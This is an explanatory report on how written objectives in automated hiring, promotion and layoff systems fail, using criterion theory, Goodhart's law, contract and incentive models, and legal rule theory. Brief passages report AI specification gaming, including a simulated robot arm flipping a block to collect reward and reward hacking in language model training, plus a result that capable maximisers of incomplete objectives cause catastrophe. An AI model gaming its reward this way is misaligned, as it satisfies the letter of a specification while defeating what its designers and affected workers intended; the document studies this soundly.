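# Specification failures in automated hiring, promotion and dismissal

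## What automated hiring and promotion systems are asked to do

Automated employment decision systems are computer programs that help employers choose whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Some are simple, such as an online form that rejects anyone who ticks "no" beside a question about a driving licence. Others are statistical models that use many facts about an applicant to estimate how long that person would stay or how a supervisor would rate them. Each system follows a *specification*, a written rule, score or target that defines in advance what counts as a good decision. No specification covers everything that matters to employers, to workers or in law, and some bad decisions result from these omissions even when nothing has malfunctioned.

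Estimates of how widespread these systems are vary greatly depending on who runs the survey. The most useful current figure for hiring comes from SHRM, the US association of human resources (HR) professionals, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of the respondents, 39% said their HR departments use AI and 27% reported using it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% had AI somewhere in HR. These figures are approximate, because SHRM did not weight the answers and its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. They probably understate how many applicants are screened by a written rule, since large employers are more likely to use AI and each receive more applications, and HR managers may not count a plain filter as AI.

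Companies that sell résumé services publish much higher numbers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. In a Resume Genius poll, described in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly 80% of hiring managers said they use AI. Such polls differ widely on outright rejection. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), which appears to be a notice of the MyPerfectResume poll, reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before a human looks at them. In the Resume Genius poll, 19% said AI screens out some candidates by rules that people set, and 6% said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Respondents must have understood the questions differently, and neither result deserves much weight.

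The best cross-country comparison for people already in work is the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), which draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers. About 90% of the US managers said their firms had software for evaluating workers, a category that covers setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping leaderboards. The share averaged 35% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 11% in Japan. The OECD's definition includes tools with no AI in them, which suits this report because a specification need not involve AI.

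### One application, from advertisement to offer

When a large retailer is hiring for customer-service work, software affects a job seeker's chances before she applies. Sourcing tools use the job advertisement, a budget and data about people online to select who sees the advertisement. They usually optimise clicks or completed applications per dollar, which have no direct link to how well anyone would do the job.

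An applicant's form goes into an *applicant tracking system*, software that stores, filters and often ranks job applications. The system applies *knockout filters*, rules that reject any application that fails a single condition. Each filter passes or rejects the applicant based on her answers to questions such as whether she may legally work in the country or can work Saturdays. The filter does not optimise anything. Someone may have set the condition because the job requires it, or only to cut thousands of applications down to a number that recruiters can read, and the rule would look the same in both cases.

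The system next ranks the applicant, using the text of her résumé and the job description to produce a score, a star rating or a place in a list. Some tools optimise for how closely the two texts match, while others optimise for a predicted outcome, such as whether a recruiter would invite her to interview. SHRM found that HR used AI mostly for routine work such as parsing résumés, scheduling interviews and running job advertisements. Matching candidates to jobs was among the more advanced uses.

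The retailer may then send her an online test or a simulated customer call. The system turns her answers into a score, usually with a pass mark. The developer has chosen and weighted the questions so that scores track some record of how existing employees perform.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) obtained data on 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by a single vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, a higher share than chance would produce. An applicant who does badly under one employer's specification may therefore do badly under the next employer's too.

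An applicant who gets through screening records answers to set questions or talks to an interviewer who fills in a form. This stage turns the speech or notes into a mark for each competency and a total. If a model does the marking, its developer has normally trained it to agree with human raters, so it reproduces whatever those raters rewarded, good or bad.

At the offer stage, the software takes a candidate's accumulated scores, a salary band and a start date, and produces a hiring decision and a salary. An employer can set it to fill the post quickly or to find the lowest pay the candidate is likely to accept. Often a manager makes these decisions without software.

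### The same person as an employee

Once she works there, the retailer collects more records about her. It combines her call times, sales, customer ratings and supervisor's marks into a periodic rating, which gives her a grade or a place on a leaderboard. The retailer is maximising the weighted total of these measures, whether or not anyone has thought about it in those terms.

For promotions, a retailer enters employees' ratings, length of service and perhaps a manager's estimate of their potential, and the system returns a shortlist. The stated aim is performance in the higher job, but the data mostly describe performance in the present one. For layoffs, the employer enters ratings, salaries, skills and a savings target, and the system lists the employees whose dismissal would meet the target with the smallest loss of total score.

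An employer can end up using a rating that began as feedback to decide who leaves. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, pointed out that a performance measure's advantages and drawbacks often depend on the organisation's purpose. An employer who reuses a rating because it is already in the database may never have checked whether it suits the new purpose.

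### Rules, scorecards and trained models

Those nine steps use only three ways of specifying what counts as good. An *if-then rule* ties a decision to a fact, for example "if the applicant cannot work Saturdays, reject." It allows no trade-offs, so ten years of excellent references cannot make up for a disqualifying answer.

A *weighted scorecard* does allow trade-offs, at a rate of exchange that people choose. The US Marine Corps used one in the 1980s to measure how well its riflemen did their jobs, and the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) sets out the formula:

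total = 0.60 × core tasks + 0.25 × live rifle fire + 0.15 × advanced tasks

The core score is itself a weighted sum over twelve duty areas, with land navigation weighted 3 and hand grenades weighted 1. If all the parts are on the same scale, ten extra points at live fire offset a loss of about four points in the core score.

In a *trained model* nobody sets the weights. The employer picks an outcome to predict and supplies past records, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that make the predictions miss by the least. The National Research Council works through a small invented case: 400 people with a test score of 1, 2 or 3 and a later performance grade from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (superior). The fitted line is

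predicted performance = 1.265 + 0.45 × test score

which gives predictions of about 1.72, 2.16 and 2.62. The performance grade is the fixed target, and the two numbers in the equation fall out of the data. A commercial hiring model may have hundreds of inputs where this one has a single test, but its developer still has to fix a target and let the records determine the rest.

In machine learning, an *objective function* is roughly a mathematical expression of how well a model meets a goal that people have specified (Rudner and Toner, 2021, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*). Strictly speaking, only the trained model has one. But a rule is also a function, with the value 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and a scorecard is a function whose value is the total score. All three are formal objectives because the employer applies a formula to recorded inputs and prefers people with higher values. Anything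 that is not an input affects the result only to the extent that it correlates with one, however much the employer cares about it.

These systems differ in how easily anyone can find a mistake. A reader can spot a foolish rule or a disproportionate weight. In a trained model, the mistake may lie in the choice of target or in the records used for training, and the fitted weights can still look sensible. An employer who has a language model grade résumés against a written prompt is also writing a specification, though a looser one, since the prompt leaves most of the trade-offs to the model.

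### Specification failure

A system can meet its objective and still produce the wrong result. This idea is central to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, gives an example. Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues stress that the fault lay in how the designers had specified the task, not in the learning algorithm.

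*Specification failure* is the wider term. It means that a system did what its specification said, but the outcome was bad because the specification differed from what people wanted. Even a knockout filter, which does not search for loopholes, can reject the person a shop needs. Employers who take only the top scorers and applicants who learn what scores well also put pressure on the objective. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people or systems optimise for it.

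Rudner and Toner distinguish between the *ideal specification* (what the designer wants), the *design specification* (the stand-in for that goal built into the system) and the *revealed specification* (what the system actually does). Their workplace example is a résumé tool at Amazon. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but designed it to favor résumés like those of people Amazon had already hired. In operation, the tool marked down résumés with words such as "women's". It is unclear how much Amazon relied on it.

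### The criterion problem

Psychologists who build employment tests met this difficulty decades earlier and called it the *criterion problem*. A criterion is the standard against which they check a test, such as training grades, sales or a supervisor's rating. Robert Thorndike wrote in 1949 of an "ultimate criterion", which the National Research Council quotes as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". Employers cannot record that, so they rely on an *actual criterion*, which may go wrong in two main ways. It is *deficient* when it omits part of good performance and *contaminated* when it includes something irrelevant.

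Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* illustrates deficiency and contamination with an employer's measure of an administrative assistant's performance. The measure covers typing speed, punctuality and dealings with clients. It is deficient because it leaves out filing, written communication and creativity, and contaminated because it is affected by how likeable and attractive the assistant is. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) adds two faults from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. One is unequal units, where a point in one part of the scale is worth more than a point in another. The other is distortion, where the elements are right but the weights are wrong, which is an obvious risk for scorecards.

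The National Research Council explains that when an irrelevant factor contaminates a performance measure, it does the most damage if it also affects the selection test. If supervisors give higher ratings to people they find charming, and charm also raises interview scores, a study will seem to show that the interview predicts performance, and the employer will trust it more.

Wartime pilot selection shows that tests can predict a criterion, in this case success in training, yet give little guide to the goal, performance in combat. During the Second World War the US Army Air Forces sent 1,311 men into pilot training regardless of their test scores. According to the National Research Council, every man in the lowest of nine score bands failed to finish, against 23.9% in the highest. The Navy later asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name men they would gladly have flying beside them and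 men they would not. None of the tests that psychologists had devised to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree, and an Army programme with different combat measures reached the same conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because nominations partly measure popularity, and because the men who reached combat had already survived selection and training, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation.

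More objective measures, such as sales and production figures, do not solve this problem. Gottfredson records the standard complaint that these figures capture only part of the job and vary with conditions outside the worker's control. Brown cites a 1995 meta-analysis by Bommer and colleagues in which objective and subjective measures of performance correlated at only 0.39 after statistical correction. An employer could therefore identify rather different people as its best depending on which kind of measure it used.

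The psychologists' vocabulary fits hiring software closely. Thorndike's ultimate criterion is an ideal specification, and a deficient criterion is a specification with an *omitted value*, something people care about that it does not measure. But a bad criterion now has a more direct effect, because developers train models to predict the criterion, and its faults enter every score. Psychologists mostly used it to check tests they had built on other grounds.

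Calling something a specification failure also requires saying whose goal counts as the ultimate one and what that goal is. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed work going back to 1917 and described a growing recognition that judging performance involves multiple perspectives and competing values. A layoff list may suit the finance department exactly and still fail by the standards of the workers on it, or of a court.

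### Telling a bad objective from other causes

A bad outcome is not by itself evidence of a bad specification. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm, because its designers are malicious or indifferent or because it fails in some unrelated way. Finding the cause means asking whether the objective was wrong, the measurement was poor, the software was faulty, or somebody intended the harm. The retailer's Saturday rule can produce the same rejection for any of these reasons.

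Suppose the shop is short of staff on weekday evenings and the applicant is free every evening, but the rule rejects her because she cannot work Saturdays. This is a specification failure, because the software worked and her answer was accurate, but the objective was wrong. If the shop does need people on Saturdays and she could work them, but the form asked only about "weekends" and she answered no because of Sundays, the problem is poor measurement, and the remedy is a better question. If she ticked "yes" and the system stored "no", the software was faulty, which anyone can establish by working through the rule by hand and comparing the result. If a manager added the rule to keep out people who observe a Saturday sabbath, the manager intended the harm, and better drafting would not have prevented it.

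Prediction errors belong in the same category as poor measurement. In a hypothetical example from the National Research Council, an employer who turned away everyone with the lowest test score would reject 100 people, 53 of whom would have done the job adequately or better. A more accurate test would help those 53, but rewriting the goal would not, since the goal, good performance, was right.

These distinctions are often less clear in real cases. A supervisor's rating that partly reflects how much they like the employee is a poor measure of performance, and it also becomes a wrong objective when a developer trains a model to predict it. Intent is a matter of degree. A manager who wrote the Saturday rule without considering the sabbath made a mistake about the objective. If the manager later learns whom the rule excludes and keeps it, they have moved closer to intending that result.

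## How optimising a written objective loses the values it omits

No employer can write down everything it wants from a hiring decision. Economists and lawyers know the same difficulty from contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each side must do and what it receives in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why such contracts are rarely possible. People do not foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for the unlikely ones may cost more than it saves. Some of what matters is impossible to observe, or a court could not verify it at a reasonable cost. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

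A retailer that scores applicants for customer-service jobs has the same problems. Nobody will think of every kind of person who might apply, and the application form doesn't show how someone treats a confused customer. Testing for a trait that matters once a year may not be worth the cost. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call faulty specification in AI "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and think it is a mistake to blame poor engineering alone.

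Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because custom, law and ordinary judgement fill the gaps. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase in her path, although her contract does not mention vases. She knows that people would blame her for breaking it and that she might have to pay. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A recruiter told to shortlist the candidates with the highest test scores would leave out a high scorer who had threatened the receptionist. Screening software would shortlist him unless somebody had recorded the threat and written a rule about it. A language model might fill some of these gaps from what it has learned about human customs, but the employer would not have chosen which gaps it filled.

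How much a value matters can also depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, breaking the vase hardly matters, unless the vase is sacred to the patients. A weighted scorecard cannot reflect such changes, because it trades one quality for another at a fixed rate. Persuasiveness is useful in an honest salesperson but makes a dishonest one more dangerous. A scorecard that gives it a fixed positive weight will still rank a persuasive cheat above a less persuasive but otherwise similar one. The designer could add a term for the combination of honesty and persuasiveness, but would first have to foresee the problem and find a way to measure honesty.

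### What selection does to an omitted value

Leaving a value out does no harm by itself. The value suffers when people with high scores tend to have less of it, and a standard result about the normal distribution (the bell curve) gives the size of the loss. Suppose an employer scores every applicant and hires the top share *p*. Let V be some quality of the applicants, such as how well they would do the job, and let *r* be its correlation with the score. If V and the score are both normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

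E[V | top share p] = r × φ(u)/p

The left-hand side is the average of V among the people hired. The cut-off *u* is the score that a share *p* of applicants exceed, and φ(u) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The fraction φ(u)/p is the average score of the people hired. The formula multiplies this by *r* because an applicant one standard deviation above average on the score is, on average, only *r* standard deviations above average on V.

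A realistic *r* for a structured interview is 0.42. In this kind of interview, every applicant answers the same questions and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale. The table also shows an omitted value, such as patience with slow customers, assuming its correlation with the score is −0.2. All figures except those in the first column are in standard deviations from the average applicant.

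| Share hired | Average score | Job performance (r = 0.42) | Omitted value (r = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | +0.34 | −0.16 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | +0.59 | −0.28 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | +0.87 | −0.41 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | +1.12 | −0.53 |

Few selection methods do better than this. Researchers estimate these correlations from people who were hired, and adjust them upwards to allow for the narrow range of scores. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the usual adjustments were often too large. Most of the methods that had ranked high still did, but their average correlations fell by 0.10 to 0.20. According to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, the structured interview may have replaced tests of cognitive ability as the top-ranked method. Such corrections change the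 balance between gain and loss. An employer who believed that *r* was 0.57 would expect a gain of 0.80 from hiring the top 20%, when the true gain was 0.59. The loss of patience would be 0.28 either way.

Gain and loss grow together in the table because both are multiples of the same average score. Whether selection does net harm therefore depends on how much the omitted value matters. If one standard deviation of patience is worth *w* times as much as one of performance, the total effect is

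(0.42 − 0.2w) × φ(u)/p

This is negative only when *w* is above 2.1, meaning patience matters more than twice as much as everything the employer counts as performance. That may seem unlikely for a single trait, but omitted values add up. Five of them, each half as important as performance and each with a correlation of −0.2, would together outweigh the gain. In this linear case, being choosier enlarges whichever effect is already there but cannot turn a good score into a bad one.

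The calculation's weak point is the correlation of −0.2, which is invented. An employer who does not measure patience cannot know how it correlates with the score. If the correlation is zero, selecting on the score leaves average patience unchanged, and if it is positive, average patience rises. The table also compares selection by score with random selection, whereas the usual alternative is a manager's judgement, which also leaves things out.

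### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. Its examples come from wind gauges and school tests, but each has a counterpart in hiring.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. An applicant may interview well because she is able or because the questions happened to suit her, and top scorers have usually had some of both advantages. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) models a score as the true value plus independent noise. If *r* is the correlation between the score and the true value, a share *r*² of the best candidate's lead over the average is real and the rest is noise. At *r* = 0.42 the real share is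 about 18%, so for a candidate who scores 20 points above average, roughly 3.5 of those points reflect ability. The benefit of a larger pool grows slowly. The best of 10,000 applicants will typically score about 1.5 times as far above the average as the best of 100.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as apparently the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct the estimate. The correction gives the employer more realistic expectations, but it doesn't change how the candidates rank if all the scores are equally noisy.

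The score also predicts performance less well among the people it has selected. Under the table's assumptions, its correlation with performance is 0.42 among all applicants, about 0.21 within the top 20% and about 0.14 within the top 1%. A manager who uses the same interview score to choose between finalists therefore does only slightly better than choosing at random.

A longer chain of proxies adds to the problem. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim points out that two correlations do not guarantee a third. Tall people and well-coordinated people are both better at basketball, yet tall people tend to be less well coordinated. If an interview score has a correlation of 0.42 with supervisors' ratings, and those ratings have the correlation of 0.39 that Brown cites with objective measures such as sales, the correlation between the interview score and sales could be anything from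 about −0.67 to almost 1, so an employer who cares about sales has to check the score against sales.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection favours cases unlike those in which the relationship between the measure and the goal was observed. Suppose a retailer's records cover hires with up to ten years' experience, and the more experienced ones stayed longer. A model that extends this trend in a straight line will rank an applicant with thirty years' experience first, though that person may leave as soon as a senior job comes up. The straight line may have been too simple a model all along, or the relationship may change at some point, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate subtypes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in the training of language models. Early on, high reward goes with real quality, but strong optimisation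 then leads to outputs of a kind rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features start to dominate the reward.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected with it, and the goal does not change with it. A retailer might notice that employees who take an optional training course get better ratings, and make the course compulsory for promotion. If keen employees had been choosing the course and also working harder, completing it no longer shows who is keen, and the course may never have improved anyone's work.

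*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. Applicants who learn what a résumé filter rewards are the obvious example, but recruiters can also be that party. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the possibly untrue story of the cobra effect, in which British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A recruitment agency paid a fee for each vacancy it fills has a similar opportunity, because it can earn a second fee by refilling the post when the first recruit leaves.

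### When choosier selection starts to do harm

The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so very large ones are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends heavily on the *tail* of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often extreme values occur. With a heavy tail, pushing the measure further can become useless for the goal, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful to it, which they call the strong form.

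An invented example shows how this could happen in hiring. Suppose one applicant in 200 gets the maximum score only because her résumé repeats the wording of the advertisement, and these applicants are average at the job. For everyone else, the correlation between score and performance is 0.42, as before. In the top 20%, the lucky applicants are 2.5% of the group and barely affect its average performance. In the top 5%, they are a tenth of the group, and average performance is still about 0.80 standard deviations above that of the whole pool. In the top 1%, they are half the group, and the average falls to about 0.61. An employer who hired only the top 0.5% would hire only these applicants and do no better than by choosing at random. A study of the score's overall validity would hardly detect the fault, because it affects so few people.

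According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that exceptional people are more common than extremely large errors. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in earlier proofs that the error is independent of the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising with the measure even as the correlation between goal and measure falls towards zero, a case they call benign. Their proof that the goal keeps rising requires the goal to vary more than the error. An interview whose scores have a correlation of 0.42 with the goal and independent error would fall far short of this condition, because its error variance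 would be nearly five times the goal's. However, even without this condition, the selection formula shows that the goal keeps rising as long as the correlation is positive.

In the other case, the error has a heavy tail, and large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal. The average value of the goal then falls towards its minimum as the cut-off rises. A confident manner could have this effect if it earned very high interview marks and was most common among people who would do the job badly.

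It is unclear how often hiring scores behave this way. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy-tailed measures are. Many hiring scores have a maximum, which rules out enormous errors but not a cluster of undeserved top marks. An employer that cannot rule out such a cluster is probably safer using the score to find a fairly large group of good applicants and then choosing among them on other evidence.

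### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Selection is limited to the people who apply, so an objective can do more damage when it governs how people or machines use limited resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions this damage is inevitable and has no limit. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective covers only some of them. The machine changes the world step by step to score higher on that objective.

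The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective contains only the first two. Total value is the sum of all four, and because space and attention are limited, their squares can add up to no more than 100. If the four are balanced evenly, each is 5 and the total is 20. If the system puts everything into revenue and engagement, each of those rises to about 7.1, the other two drop to zero, and the total is about 14. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends lower than it began whichever two attributes the designers put in the objective.

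The theorem requires more than an omitted attribute. Resources must be limited, so that more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Trade-offs that were worthwhile at first must become bad ones, which happens if each further gain is worth less or takes more resources. The machine must also pursue the same objective indefinitely. If these conditions hold and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, total value eventually falls below any given level. Hiring meets these conditions only partly, and managing existing staff comes closer.

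| Condition | Choosing among applicants | Managing employees |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits something of value | Almost always | Almost always |
| More of a measured quality eventually costs some of an omitted one | Only if the two are negatively correlated in the pool | Yes, because working time is limited |
| Further gains are worth less or cost more | Often | Often |
| The omitted quality can fall very low | No lower than the worst applicant | Further, until people resign or a law intervenes |
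| Optimisation of the same objective never stops | No, the list of applicants is finite | Nearly, if the employer keeps raising targets |

The theorem therefore does not show that a hiring score must end in disaster, because a single round of hiring stops when the jobs are full and cannot make any applicant less patient. The theorem applies better to an employer who rates the same people every month and keeps demanding a higher score. Even then, it describes the long run, and total value may rise for some time before it falls.

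Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that changing the conditions can prevent the loss. If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. People can also keep total value rising by revising the objective at intervals. This works only if the objective always contains the attributes that matter most at the time, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change things faster than people can respond. An employer who reviews a target every year while managers act on it every day may not meet the last requirement.

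*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by measuring how much information an objective carries about what people want. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the objective will cause a catastrophe. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some objective will always improve on the present state of affairs. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. A program that ranks a list of applicants is about as limited as an optimiser can be, so the second result is more relevant to hiring.

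### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

Unlike the machine in the theorem, employees have aims of their own and respond to rewards. Kerr described the usual mistake in the title of a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled the idea mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, some easier to measure than others, and the employer decides how much pay should depend on the measurements.

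"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses", a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, uses as its leading example a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in order to teach what the tests covered. In the paper's model both sides can be right, because rewarding one task increases effort on it and may also draw effort away from the others.

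Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. If the worker would put some effort into both, the best bonus per unit of measured output is

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + Rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The C terms describe how quickly further effort becomes a burden, and C₁₂ describes how effort on one task affects the burden of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the worker takes from task 2 for each extra unit spent on task 1. The numerator is the value of extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. In the denominator, R is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of chance in the measurement. A higher value of either makes a bonus less attractive, because the worker bears the uncertainty.

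A call centre, for example, may be able to count calls but not tell whether the callers' problems were solved. If an extra unit of effort on taking calls is worth £10 but displaces half a unit of effort on solving problems, the best bonus depends on what problem-solving is worth. At £8 a unit, the net gain is £10 − £4 = £6, so the best bonus is 40% smaller than it would be if nothing were displaced. At £20 a unit, the loss cancels the gain and the best bonus is zero, even when the count of calls is perfectly accurate. When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

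Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider jobs in which the unmeasured task is essential, such as a builder's renovation of a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and if the builder puts no effort into these, the job is worth nothing. The best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time. This result assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If they would not, a fixed wage would get neither task done.

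The paper's evidence is consistent with the model but does not test it directly. Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of whether an electronics firm employed its own sales staff instead of outside agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to look after it while they pursue sales. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus would have less reason to do so.

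The model is about pay, but a score that decides promotion or dismissal gives employees a similar, perhaps stronger, incentive. If an employer counts how often staff use AI tools, staff have a reason to use them even when the tools don't help. The model suggests that weakening the incentive can be better than adding more measures, since every new measure still leaves something out.

Another remedy is to divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks into another with weaker incentives. The call centre could give simple enquiries to a team with call targets and complaints to a salaried team. This would not help when a single call needs someone who is both quick and patient.

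## Fixed rules and the candidates they wrongly exclude

A knockout filter can reject good applicants even when Goodhart's law is not involved, because someone writes the rule before seeing the applicants. The rule treats everyone in a given class the same way, such as all applicants without a driving licence.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart notes that a large society has to govern mainly through general rules, because nobody could give every person separate directions. Laws therefore refer to classes of people, acts and things, and they work only if people can recognise what belongs to each class. Usually people can, but general words have what Hart called *open texture*, meaning that doubtful cases surround the clear ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car with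 an electric motor. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

Hiring software has to settle cases that its rules don't clearly cover. If a form asks "Do you have two years' retail experience?", someone who ran a weekend market stall for four years must guess whether the employer would count it. A judge could ask what the rule was for, but the filter receives only the applicant's yes or no.

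The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with a harder case. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but keeping it out may not serve the rule's purpose. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller largely agreed with Hart about doubtful cases but denied that words alone could settle even the clear ones. Many wrongful rejections in hiring are probably of this kind. A woman who spent eight months nursing her father clearly has an eight-month gap in her employment, but the employer doesn't know whether the gap makes her any worse at the job.

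Schauer's earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), analysed every such rule as a generalisation that links a fact to something the rule-maker cares about. A restaurant, for example, bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out quiet dogs, and *under-inclusive* because it lets in noisy children. If a retailer requires a driving licence so that staff can travel between branches, the requirement has the same two problems. It excludes someone who could easily cycle the mile between two shops and admits someone with a licence but no car.

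Schauer did not regard such rules as defective, as the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew notes in her review of the book. In conversation, people qualify a generalisation as soon as someone points out an exception, but a rule is *entrenched*, which means that it decides the case even when following it doesn't serve its purpose. If people dropped the rule whenever it seemed to misfire, they would be treating it only as advice.

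### What rigid rules are good for

Fixed rules have advantages. An applicant who knows that a job requires a licence can get one or apply elsewhere. Checking for a licence costs almost nothing, and a recruiter cannot waive the requirement for a friend's son. Schauer defends rules as ways of allocating power among decision-makers, and a knockout filter does this by moving a decision from the recruiter who handles the application to whoever set the filter.

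Applying a fixed rule without review makes sense if a recruiter would make more or worse mistakes than the rule does. Suppose a licence filter rejects 100 people, 20 of whom could have done the job. A recruiter who reviews all 100 might rescue 15 of those 20 but also pass 25 of the 80 who were unsuitable. The recruiter would then make 30 mistakes, including the 5 capable applicants still rejected, compared with the rule's 20. If all mistakes are equally bad, the employer should apply the rule without review. Early in hiring, though, wrongful rejections are worse, because an interview can still catch an unsuitable applicant, while a capable one who has been rejected is not considered again. If a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful pass, the recruiter does slightly better than the rule.

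Employers often give up some of the advantages of fixed rules. A filter is predictable only to applicants who know about it, so applicants cannot plan around an undisclosed rule that rejects people for gaps in employment. Control over who gets rejected may also rest with a manager who has since left. *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Joseph Fuller, Manjari Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 72% of the employers surveyed said they reused the old advertisement or changed it only slightly when hiring for a middle-skill job, roughly one that does not need a degree. Requirements accumulate as managers add new ones without removing old ones.

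### How filters compound

Suppose that each of ten filters passes 90% of the applicants who could do the job, and that failing one filter makes an applicant no more or less likely to fail another. The share who survive all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each of ten filters passes 90% of the capable applicants who reach it, the employer loses 65% of its capable applicants, although no single filter looks harsh. To keep 90% of them, the employer would need each filter to pass about 99%.

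Real filters are seldom independent. A parent who left work for two years may fail on the employment gap, on recent experience and on an expired certificate. If the ten filters all rejected the same tenth of capable applicants, 90% would pass, but if each rejected a different tenth, none would. An employer can therefore infer little about the overall pass rate from each filter's pass rate without knowing how the filters overlap.

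A hypothetical pool of capable applicants shows what happens in between. In this pool, 80% have had conventional careers and pass any given filter 98% of the time. The other 20% have had unconventional careers and pass 58% of the time. Each filter still passes 90% of the pool, but the results of any two filters now have a correlation of about 0.28.

| Number of filters | Survivors if filters are independent | Survivors in the mixed pool | Survivors among unconventional applicants |
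|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% | 20% |
| 5 | 59% | 74% | 7% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.4% |

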